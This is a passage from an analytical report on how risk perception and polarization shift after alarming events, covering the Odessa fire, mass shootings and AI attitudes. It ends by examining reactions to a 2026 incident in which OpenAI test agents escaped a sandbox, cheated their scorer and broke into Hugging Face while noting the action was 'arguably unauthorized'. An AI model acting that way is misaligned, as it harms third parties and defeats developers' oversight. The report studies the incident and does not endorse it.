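Questioning the same people before and after an accident solves part of this problem, but researchers rarely know where the next accident will be. *The Dynamics of Risk Perception* (Rogers, 1997) uses a survey of residents of Odessa, Texas, that happened to take place in the spring of 1992. That August, lightning started a fire at a chemical plant there, which forced a large evacuation but killed nobody and caused few injuries. Rogers questioned residents again the following spring, and 147 of the original 244 answered the questions about risk both times.

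Residents' average estimate of the chance of a toxic release had not changed significantly. Living inside the evacuation zone made no significant difference to how people's estimates changed. When Rogers asked residents to recall the day of the fire, their sense of danger seemed to have risen and fallen by the hour and then settled near its earlier level, both inside and outside the zone. These memories were collected months later, so they are weaker evidence than the two surveys.

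Rogers compared Odessa with La Porte, another Texas town. La Porte had not had an accident, but a dispute over a permit for a proposed hazardous waste incinerator had been running there for years. Perceived risk in La Porte rose significantly between 1992 and 1993. The proposal caused more lasting alarm than the fire at an existing facility in Odessa.

He attributes the difference to what each event added to people's experience. Someone who had lived near the Odessa plant for one year had spent about 5,840 waking hours there without an accident. The emergency lasted eight to ten hours, less than 0.2% of that time. Residents of La Porte had no uneventful years with the incinerator to weigh against the alarming things they heard about it. If a quarter of what they read and heard was negative, the bad news had a weight of 25%. The calculation is rough, since an hour of fire ought to count for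 more than an uneventful hour, but it does explain how a frightening event can have so little effect on people's views.

Rogers did not divide residents into supporters and opponents of the plant, so the study doesn't test polarization. Most people reported some change in perceived risk over the study period, and the steady average in Odessa could hide increases and decreases that cancelled out. The panel does show that a community's average risk estimate can be unchanged several months after an alarming event close to home.

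AI systems could resemble either case. A model that millions of people have used without trouble is like the Odessa plant, and one more incident may barely change their opinion of it. Systems that nobody has built yet are like the incinerator, because people can judge them only by what they hear.

### Mass shootings and gun control

The most thorough research on whether a shocking event further divides people who already disagree is about mass shootings, not technological accidents. Americans' views on gun control closely follow party lines, and large surveys record both respondents' party and where they live. Even so, researchers using the same data have reached three different conclusions.

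Newman and Hartman, in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, found that people who lived nearer to a mass shooting were more supportive of stricter gun control, equally so in both parties. Barney and Schaffner then reanalyzed part of the data, following the same people over three rounds of interviews. They found no effect on average, but Democrats living within 25 miles of a shooting became somewhat more supportive of restrictions, while Republicans at that distance became less supportive. This is belief polarization in the strict sense, and the clearest case in these studies of real events.

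The analysis discussed in Tufts Now's interview with Schaffner, *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019), covered people near mass shootings, and its evidence that opinion polarized was mixed. *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity* (Baxter-King, 2024) describes it as "some evidence of polarizing effects". The interview overstates the result by presenting it as a general rule that opinion polarizes after each shooting.

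The dispute is mainly about who counts as exposed. The average respondent in Newman and Hartman's full analysis lived 84 miles from a shooting, which might have happened up to 44 years before the interview. In a later reply, Newman and Hartman argued that both teams had wrongly included people with earlier shootings nearby. Those people might already have reacted, so another shooting would seem to have little effect on them.

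Yamauchi pointed to a different problem. Researchers estimate the effect of a shooting by comparing how opinion changed near it with how opinion changed farther away, which works only if opinion in the two places would otherwise have changed in the same way. If Democrats in one area were already warming to gun control faster than Democrats elsewhere, a shooting there would appear to have caused the difference. Yamauchi looked at shootings between 2012 and 2014 and used the previous two years to check for existing trends. He found that shootings neither raised support for gun control nor polarized opinion, but that some people who had answered "don't know" now had an opinion. This effect was concentrated in places with no shooting within 100 miles in the previous decade.

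That resembles the drop in neutrality after Three Mile Island. In both cases, uncommitted people changed most visibly, and an observer who saw fewer people in the middle could easily conclude that existing supporters and opponents had become firmer in their views.

Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used a different national survey covering 1987 to 2018. They found that mass shootings increased support for gun permits only among Democrats. This widens the gap between the parties, even though Republican support did not change. School shootings were an exception and raised support among Republicans too. Perhaps they leave less room for competing explanations, or parents in both parties imagine their own children there.

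Baxter-King had much more frequent data, with nearly 500,000 interviews from weekly surveys between July 2019 and January 2021, a period with ten mass shootings. He compared people near a shooting with similar people elsewhere, and looked for sudden nationwide changes in the days after a shooting. Attitudes to gun policy did not change appreciably in either comparison. After two shootings with many victims on consecutive days, Americans ranked gun policy as more important than before but did not want different policies.

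This is the best evidence that mass shootings now change few minds on average. Yamauchi's test is more relevant to polarization, because the average would also be zero if the two parties moved equally far in opposite directions. By 2019, Americans had been through many shootings and heard the arguments after each, so they may have learned little from another one. The first few serious AI incidents might have more effect than later ones.

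### From laboratory stories to real events

Plous's participants read an account someone else had chosen. In ordinary life, people hear about an accident many times, usually with an interpretation, and some are close enough to be in danger. Each of these differences could make real accidents more divisive than laboratory accounts, but the evidence that they do is limited.

Repeated coverage seems to matter mainly by keeping an event in view. Support for nuclear power fell for a second time when the report on Three Mile Island came out, seven months after the accident. La Porte's residents had years of meetings and news stories. The content of the coverage matters too. *Nuclear waste* (1987) surveyed 805 people in southwest England before and after a television documentary with a definite message about the safety of the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant, and found that average opinion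 moved significantly against nuclear power. Supporters and opponents who follow different outlets could receive different messages about the same accident, and would then be responding to different evidence.

Political leaders might also influence how their followers interpret an event. After Fukushima, the British government quickly repeated its commitment to nuclear power and to strict safety rules, and public support soon recovered, though this doesn't show that the government caused the recovery. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion*, politicians' responses to shootings hardly affected views on gun reform. However, participants saw each message only once, whereas voters hear their own side's arguments for weeks.

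Personal exposure had less effect than one might expect. People inside Odessa's evacuation zone changed their views no differently from those outside it, and Baxter-King found no shift in policy views among people near shootings. The main evidence that exposure matters is Barney and Schaffner's finding that views split among people near shootings.

Most AI incidents so far have not affected one area more than others, and people everywhere hear about them at about the same time, so researchers can't compare residents who lived near the event with residents who lived far away. To measure how an incident changes people's views, they would need frequent surveys that began before it and recorded both how dangerous people think AI is and why. Otherwise they will have to ask people afterward how much the incident changed their minds.

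## Do members of the public read evidence about AI through their prior attitudes?

Members of the public read evidence about AI through their prior attitudes, at least when the evidence takes some work to understand. In two German experiments, people who disliked AI were more likely to misread figures that favored it, and people who liked AI were more likely to misread figures that favored humans. The experiments did not test whether this drives the two groups further apart. In the United States, views on AI still depend only weakly on party, though there are signs that this is changing. While the link is weak, an incident is less likely to split the public along party lines.

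### A small table that most people misread

The German experiments used a task from research on gun control. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study in a two-by-two table. Some read that the table counted patients whose rash got better or worse, with and without a skin cream. Others read that the same numbers counted cities where crime had risen or fallen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the numbers favored the cream or the ban in some versions and counted against it in others.

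The two rows cover different numbers of cases, so a person has to compare proportions to get the right answer. Most people take a shortcut, such as comparing the two largest numbers, and the researchers chose numbers for which the usual shortcuts give the wrong answer. Overall, 59% of participants answered incorrectly.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin cream table. In the gun version, liberals did better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it showed the opposite. Surprisingly, this effect was larger among people with high numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the inclination to use it. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it matched their politics than if it clashed with them. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues explained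 this as selective effort, in which numerate people stop at the shortcut's answer if they like it and do the sum if they don't.

This finding became the well-known claim that clever people are the most biased. The estimate behind it was imprecise, since the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, and the claim has held up poorly since. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that politics affected how people read the data, but not that numerate people were more biased. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the more numerate were *more* likely to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. Kahan objected that the study's design and sample differed too much from his to count as a replication. In emails published in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), a post on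 the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one of the two researchers agreed that "conceptual replication" would have been a better term and that they could have had more participants and more conservatives.

The best test so far is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which addresses the complaint about samples. The researchers gave the task to 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, health care and illegal immigration. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control alone,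 the bias was 19 points among less numerate people and about 2 points among the more numerate, which is the reverse of the original pattern, though that difference could be due to chance. Of the ten earlier attempts they counted by other teams, one replicated the numeracy claim, six failed to, and three had mixed results.

So the bias itself is real, but being good with numbers doesn't seem to make it worse.

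### Parking permits, self-driving cars and reoffending

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, adapted the task to AI in two experiments whose plans they had publicly registered in advance. In the first, 1,692 German adults read about a survey of people who had applied for a residents' parking permit. One version of the table compared applications processed by clerks with those processed entirely by AI. Participants saw everything below except the last column.

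| Who processed the applications | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 | 348 ÷ 446 = 78% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 202 ÷ 243 = 83% |

The AI did better, although the clerks had more satisfied applicants (348 versus 202). Someone who compares only those two numbers will choose the clerks, and so will someone who looks only at the top row and sees that far more people were satisfied than dissatisfied. Another version swapped the numbers so that the clerks did better. Two more versions used the same numbers but labeled the rows "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which let the researchers measure how well people read the table when it wasn't about AI.

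Before seeing a table, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their positive attitudes to AI (such as finding it useful or exciting) and their negative ones (such as finding it error-prone or sinister). They also said how much they agreed that the government should regulate AI more strictly.

Attitudes to AI made no difference to how people read the tables about municipalities, but they made a large difference when the rows compared clerks with AI. Compared with people who saw the neutral labels, people whose attitudes strongly favored the correct answer were about 20 points more likely to find it, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely to. Views on regulation had no significant effect.

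The second experiment, with 2,464 people, covered two more serious uses of AI. One table compared how often self-driving and conventional cars had a dangerous failure on test drives. The other compared how well psychiatric experts and a computer program predicted whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release.

| Case | Correct answers | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of views on stricter regulation |
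|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 52% | About 20 points either way | None clear |
| Self-driving cars | 66% | Similar to permits | Slight and uncertain |
| Predicting reoffending | 61% | Fewer correct when the answer was unwelcome, no clear gain when it was welcome | Up to 15 points fewer correct when the answer was unwelcome |

The effect of attitudes appeared in all three cases, even though parking permits and prisons have little in common. The weak effect of views on regulation is less certain. Hemesath and Tepe planned to combine several questions about regulation, but people's answers to them were barely related, so they used only one. When they tried another, about whether each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were noticeably larger, especially for reoffending. It is therefore too early to conclude that people's views on AI policy only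 weakly predict how they will read the evidence.

The 52% for parking permits is barely above chance. Many participants were probably guessing or using a shortcut, and their attitude to AI may have determined which guess felt right. This could reflect what they wanted to be true or what they honestly expected of AI, and this design can't separate the two. But participants only had to say which row did better in the table, so a wrong answer was an error even if it matched a strong prior.

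### From misreading to polarization

Hemesath and Tepe measured whether people read the evidence correctly. They did not ask participants afterwards how good they thought AI was at these jobs, so the experiments can't show that anyone's view changed or that the views of enthusiasts and sceptics diverged.

Misreading evidence could still lead to polarization. The large studies of parallel updating mostly prevented such misreading by telling people which side the evidence supported. Suppose instead that people have to work out the result themselves, and that half of them get it right when the labels are neutral. If strong attitudes raise or lower that share by 20 points, about 70% of the strongest enthusiasts but only 30% of the strongest sceptics would correctly conclude that the AI had outperformed the clerks. Most people in each group would then believe that the figures supported their side.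 If they all adjusted their views sensibly based on what they thought they had read, the groups would move apart. The same would happen if the clerks had done better, except that most of the sceptics would be right.

How easily prior attitudes bias people's reading of evidence depends on how the figures are presented. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave British participants a table about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or decreased support for extremism, then showed them the same table again with help interpreting it. In the first experiment, the help was a paragraph explaining the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers printed the percentages in the table.

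| Participants and what the table showed | Correct at first | Correct with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Most authoritarian: extremism rose | 64% | 64% |
| Most authoritarian: extremism fell | 31% | 62% |
| Least authoritarian: extremism rose | 47% | 74% |
| Least authoritarian: extremism fell | 66% | 87% |

"Authoritarian" here refers to scores on a questionnaire about obedience, tradition and punishment. The most authoritarian participants had been 33 points worse at reading the result they would presumably dislike, and the percentages almost eliminated that gap. The experiment had no control group that saw the plain table twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The comparison also covers only the 171 people with the most extreme scores who saw this topic. Even so, the contrast with the first experiment suggests that people will accept an unwelcome result they can see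 at a glance but won't work through a paragraph of arithmetic to reach one.

This is encouraging for numerical evidence. Readers have less room for error when a company reports that its monitor caught 83% of forbidden actions than when it publishes only the counts. This is less encouraging for ambiguous incidents, because readers who agree that the monitor caught 83% can still disagree about whether that is reassuring.

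### A public talk on AI and extinction

Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how an audience's views changed when it heard arguments about AI risk. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

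*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people, from an audience of about 180, gave before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Each person chose one of seven ranges, and the average, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

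The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

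The simplest explanation is that more of what newcomers heard was new to them. Hearing a familiar argument again should barely change someone's estimate, whatever that estimate is. Kestin and Soares also suggest that the experts better appreciated the counterarguments, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which may be too few to need an explanation.

Before the event, estimates were about the same at every level of familiarity. Afterward, the newcomers were more worried than the experts. This divergence wasn't belief polarization, since people's initial estimates did not significantly predict who would change.

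The audience was a poor one for detecting polarization, however, because it included few committed opponents. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study also had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Outside events are unlikely to have changed many minds in an hour, but people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps including some who were unimpressed by the talk.

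The talk also argued openly for one conclusion, unlike a report of an ambiguous incident.

### Is AI a partisan issue?

Researchers who study polarization in the United States mostly use disputes in which the parties took sides long ago, but so far the parties have not divided that way over AI. In a national survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, two-thirds said the government has done too little to rein in AI, with similar proportions of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Politicians have sometimes agreed across party lines too. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down*, although President Trump later issued an executive order limiting what states could do.

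Each party is also divided internally. An opinion piece in City Journal that favors wider use of AI says part of the American right sees it as a source of growth, while another part is among its most determined opponents because of concerns about children's safety, social disorder and the power of large technology companies. Individuals can be divided too. Many respondents in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of public attitudes and awareness of EU rules, were both hopeful and fearful about AI, though politics was more closely tied to views on regulation among people who saw AI mainly as a risk.

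Kahan and colleagues explain why an issue's weak ties to party should reduce polarization. A person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but holding the "wrong" one may lose them the trust of friends and colleagues. It can therefore make sense for individuals to believe what their group believes, even if everyone is worse off as a result. Very few factual questions work this way. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, because nobody treats the answer as a sign of loyalty. As long as the same is true of AI, a Republican who finds an AI incident alarming has little to lose by saying so.

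A divided party also gives its members no agreed interpretation to copy. Party signals have a strong influence, as Little and Nunnari found with party endorsements of ballot proposals.

People can read evidence in a biased way even when their biases don't follow party lines. Hemesath and Tepe found that attitudes to AI had large effects, which varied little with participants' political ideology. After an incident, supporters and opponents of binding limits could move further apart even if Democrats and Republicans, each a mixture of both, moved in parallel. A poll that reported results only by party would not show this divergence.

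### What could divide the parties

Opinions of some AI companies have begun to divide along party lines. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026). The gaps for Nvidia and Meta have also widened, but Anthropic's is only 1 point. The Washington Times (2026) links the change to an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. The timing fits that explanation, but we can't tell from it whether people were following their leaders or reacting to the companies' own conduct.

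Economic beliefs may also divide the public. A study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* found that people's ideas about AI's economic effects already tend to match political divides in North America, and that politicians could exploit this (reported in Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so the case studies are a useful check on the survey. The researchers argue that a new issue may become a party dispute because of how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, or which established policy area the issue falls into. For example, a bill on algorithms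 in policing may divide the parties because they already disagree about policing. Early sponsors of AI laws could often avoid this by placing a proposal in a less contentious area, which the researchers call subsystem shopping. The sponsors also relied on academics whom both parties trusted.

These opportunities narrowed as AI became associated with issues on which the parties already had fixed positions and lobbyists became better organized. Agreement on mild measures also gave way to disputes over stronger ones, which is a bad sign for supporters of binding international limits, since these are among the strongest measures proposed. A treaty could also bring in older disagreements about national sovereignty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people to choose between sets of rules for AI, found that left-right ideology did not strongly predict their choices. But people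 with internationalist attitudes preferred international to national regulation, while people with nationalist attitudes had almost no preference. Where parties already disagree about international institutions, voters who are equally worried about AI could still divide over a treaty.

News coverage may also give each side a different idea of what the danger is. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the risks in news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Right-leaning American outlets most often covered malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets most often covered social, economic and environmental harm. The collection left out articles behind paywalls, so it may not represent what subscribers read. Still, when a Republican and a Democrat both tell a pollster that AI worries them, the Republican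 may be thinking of a foreign hacker and the Democrat of a lost job. If a model used a stolen password without anyone telling it to, the incident wouldn't clearly fit either worry, so politicians and commentators on both sides would have plenty of room to interpret it.

Party differences in trust may matter more than differences over policy. In the 2023 survey analyzed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions on AI, and people who trusted the government were more likely to. Trust in a lab can also determine whether its incident report makes a reader more or less worried. If Democrats come to distrust OpenAI much more than Republicans do, its reports could push the parties apart even if both start out equally worried.

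## How did rival camps read the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026?

Most commentators accepted the same basic account of the Hugging Face break-in but disagreed about how to describe it, what had caused it and what governments should do. Their explanations did not reliably predict the policies they supported. For example, some of those who most disliked talk of "rogue" AI also wanted strict new rules for AI companies.

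### From a bare announcement to agreed facts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models began accessing the internet on July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and obtained limited internal data. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI system had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to the break-in the next day, and told the public on July 21.

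At first the public knew little more than that. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Early accounts, including Willison's (2026) *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, said the model had wanted to steal the answers to its test.

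On August 26 OpenAI published its technical report, and three outside investigators published their own. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents had already found the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had done so. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, their efforts did not improve their scores.

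OpenAI's report was also more embarrassing than its first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late June, for example, staff traced an alert to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them.

The two reports settled much of what people had been guessing about in July, including how many agents were involved, their apparent motive and how long OpenAI had overlooked the problem, but did much less to resolve disagreement about what the break-in meant.

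### Arguing about words

On August 29 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two reports in plain English in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), which spread widely. He described three "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI, the last of which took over part of the company. He compared the agent that founded one of them to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this account "dangerously misleading" in a reply that Marcus (2026) reprinted and endorsed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth didn't dispute the events and agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things", but he objected to sentences in which agents felt giddy, wanted things, assumed things or died. He argued that agents are software and experience nothing, so this language distracts people from OpenAI's lax containment,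 misleads them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

The charge of distraction is only partly fair to Patel, who also called AI training sloppy and suggested that OpenAI had been lazy about its scorer. Whether his language misleads people about the agents' reasons depends on the word. "Giddy" explains nothing the agents did, but "believed" is harder to give up, since the agents kept going after they had the answers only because they were wrong about the scorer. The investigators' explanation relies on that mistaken belief. Someone who dislikes the word could say that the agents acted as though the scorer would check, but that is a longer version of the same explanation, and people can accept either version without thinking that agents are conscious.

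People had already argued in July about whether the word "rogue" was accurate. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was accurate if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than the model having malicious goals of its own.

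Besides disagreeing about a word, Hobbhahn and Woodward disagree about whether the agent did what it was asked. Woodward claimed it did, while Hobbhahn said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The August reports support Hobbhahn on this point. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and many agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment. A few refused to take part for that reason.

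The choice of words could have legal consequences too. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states. They argued that investigators who focus on the models' behavior and neglect managers' decisions may build OpenAI's defense for it.

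### A dangerous model or a careless company?

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the main split over what caused the Hugging Face break-in and similar events. Industry critics blamed security lapses by the companies, while others feared that agents with such abilities could break away and pursue their own agenda.

Both sides could use the same evidence. During the attack, one agent reasoned that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes this line in its account of misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended. The AI researcher Gary Marcus read out the same line in a PBS television interview published by Brangham and Norris. To him, it showed that OpenAI had no proper monitoring, since a system should have been watching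 for that kind of statement. Both uses are legitimate, because the agent went ahead despite its doubts and nobody stopped it.

Patel and the security engineer Marius Horatau drew on the same technical report and published two days apart. Patel saw the rise and fall of civilizations in the incident, while Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blamed bad design. Engineers have known for over 30 years that sandboxes fail, he wrote, so they add further barriers and watch for escapes. In his account, OpenAI instead put a persistent model, trained to find weaknesses, in a poorly isolated environment and then seemed surprised when it used them. Horatau accepted OpenAI's sequence of events almost entirely, but argued that most of what the company presented as evidence of the model's ability was partly a product of the environment.

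This usefully corrects claims about how capable the models are, because a break-in is easier when someone has left gaps. But it explains how the agents got out better than why they tried. Each side has identified one of two necessary conditions, since an ordinary program in the same sandbox would not have attacked another company, and a properly sealed sandbox would have contained the agents.

OpenAI reported that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also estimated that its monitoring system, had it been running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face. A reader could find this reassuring, because safeguards exist that probably work, or damning, because OpenAI didn't use them.

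Both figures call for caution. OpenAI calculated the second with the monitors it had in August, after studying the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Researchers also told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

In Plous's experiments, by contrast, supporters of a technology pointed to the safeguards that had worked. At Hugging Face the safeguards had plainly failed, so people who wanted to be reassured had to point to safeguards that OpenAI could have used or could build.

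After weeks of investigation, OpenAI changed its view of what caused the break-in, the clearest such change among the published reactions. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) called the break-in a "security incident". A later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the company at first understood it primarily as a security issue but had since concluded that it was driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

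### The charge of hype

Some critics thought the bigger problem was that people had taken OpenAI's version on trust. In October, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) complained in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that credible observers had repeated industry claims about the power of AI agents, and that the resulting panic would help companies shape how the public and policymakers treat AI. He put "cheating" and "hacking" in quotation marks and argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server.

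Higgins and Horatau largely agree up to that point. But Higgins also wrote that the agents had coordinated with each other as instructed. Both August reports contradict this factual claim, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

Higgins had better grounds for doubting how much the outside investigation could establish. Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at July 7 to 13, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, though the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

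These conditions matter because how much readers trust a source can determine whether its report moves them toward or away from its conclusions. But a reason to discount the investigation is not evidence that the agents were following instructions. Much of the best evidence for Higgins's own view, that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents, comes from OpenAI's technical report.

In July, before the technical reports, the law professor Kate Klonick made a more careful version of the argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026). She thought that OpenAI, faced with a crisis, had described its own failure in a way that made its models sound awesome, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She did not think the company had staged the break-in.

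Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had seen a cruder version of this on social media, where people told him that the affair was a marketing pitch. In *A big week for AI denialism*, he called that ridiculous, noting that OpenAI had taken days to notice the attack and that law enforcement was involved. He acknowledged that OpenAI might benefit from making a security failure sound like proof of its models' ability, but doubted that this would outweigh the damage from a model it couldn't control. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. So Newton and Klonick agreed that the event was real and that OpenAI had an interest in how people described it.

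OpenAI's August account further weakens the marketing theory, because it includes admissions that a company would have little reason to put in an advertisement. OpenAI admitted to ignoring early signs, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, with significant costs and delays to its research. Still, calling the break-in a "warning shot" for the world emphasizes how powerful the models are, as Klonick had complained in July.

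### What they wanted governments to do

Klonick reports that Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argued that the break-in demonstrated the threat of superintelligent AI, renewed his call for an international ban on developing it, and compared the most advanced models to biological weapons.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In July he thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he said existing laws on cybercrime and security were probably enough. Hugging Face hosts models, so broad new rules on them could affect its business directly.

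| Commentator | Main explanation of the break-in | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Models are advancing toward a superintelligence that nobody could control | An international ban on developing superintelligence |
| Delangue | Models can now attack autonomously | Existing laws are probably enough |
| OpenAI | Misaligned models and missing safeguards | Better safeguards across the industry, and slower progress when necessary |
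| Marcus, in August | Weak oversight by OpenAI | Binding standards and criminal liability |
| Klonick | Careless containment by OpenAI | Mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability |

The table shows that a person's explanation of the break-in doesn't reveal which policy they favor. Miotti and Delangue were both struck by how capable the models were, but Miotti wanted a ban and Delangue saw little need for new law. OpenAI's interpretation was almost as alarming as Miotti's, but its August post mainly described what companies should do. Marcus and Klonick both played down the idea of rogue machines and wanted to put new legal duties on companies.

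In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) combined the two explanations. They described the summer's incidents as badly designed experiments but also blamed the unsolved problem of getting models to do what people intend. They concluded that governments should oversee how companies develop and test AI, even before release.

People's explanations of the break-in seem to affect which rules they prefer. The day after OpenAI's announcement, a Democratic and a Republican member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build a way to shut down their systems. Klonick, who wanted Congress to "regulate the door", objected that a kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful, when the problem was a company that had disabled its own safeguards and faced no outside oversight.

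Others thought restrictions had made the attack harder to deal with. Hugging Face could not use leading American models to defend itself because of limits on their cybersecurity abilities, so it turned to Chinese models that anyone can download. Willison concluded that unequal access to models was hurting defenders. The chipmaker Nvidia brought together more than 40 organizations to promote open security tools, though Newton considered this mostly a lobbying effort.

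Little of this argument was about international limits, since a national regulator could require a better sandbox if a badly built one was the cause. The break-in supports a treaty more directly if it shows that developers will soon be unable to control their models, but a supporter would still have to argue that countries acting alone couldn't solve the problem.

The US government's position on international control of AI did not change. President Trump still rejected it at the United Nations two months after the break-in. The government did not oppose every control on AI, since in June it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

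### What they had said before

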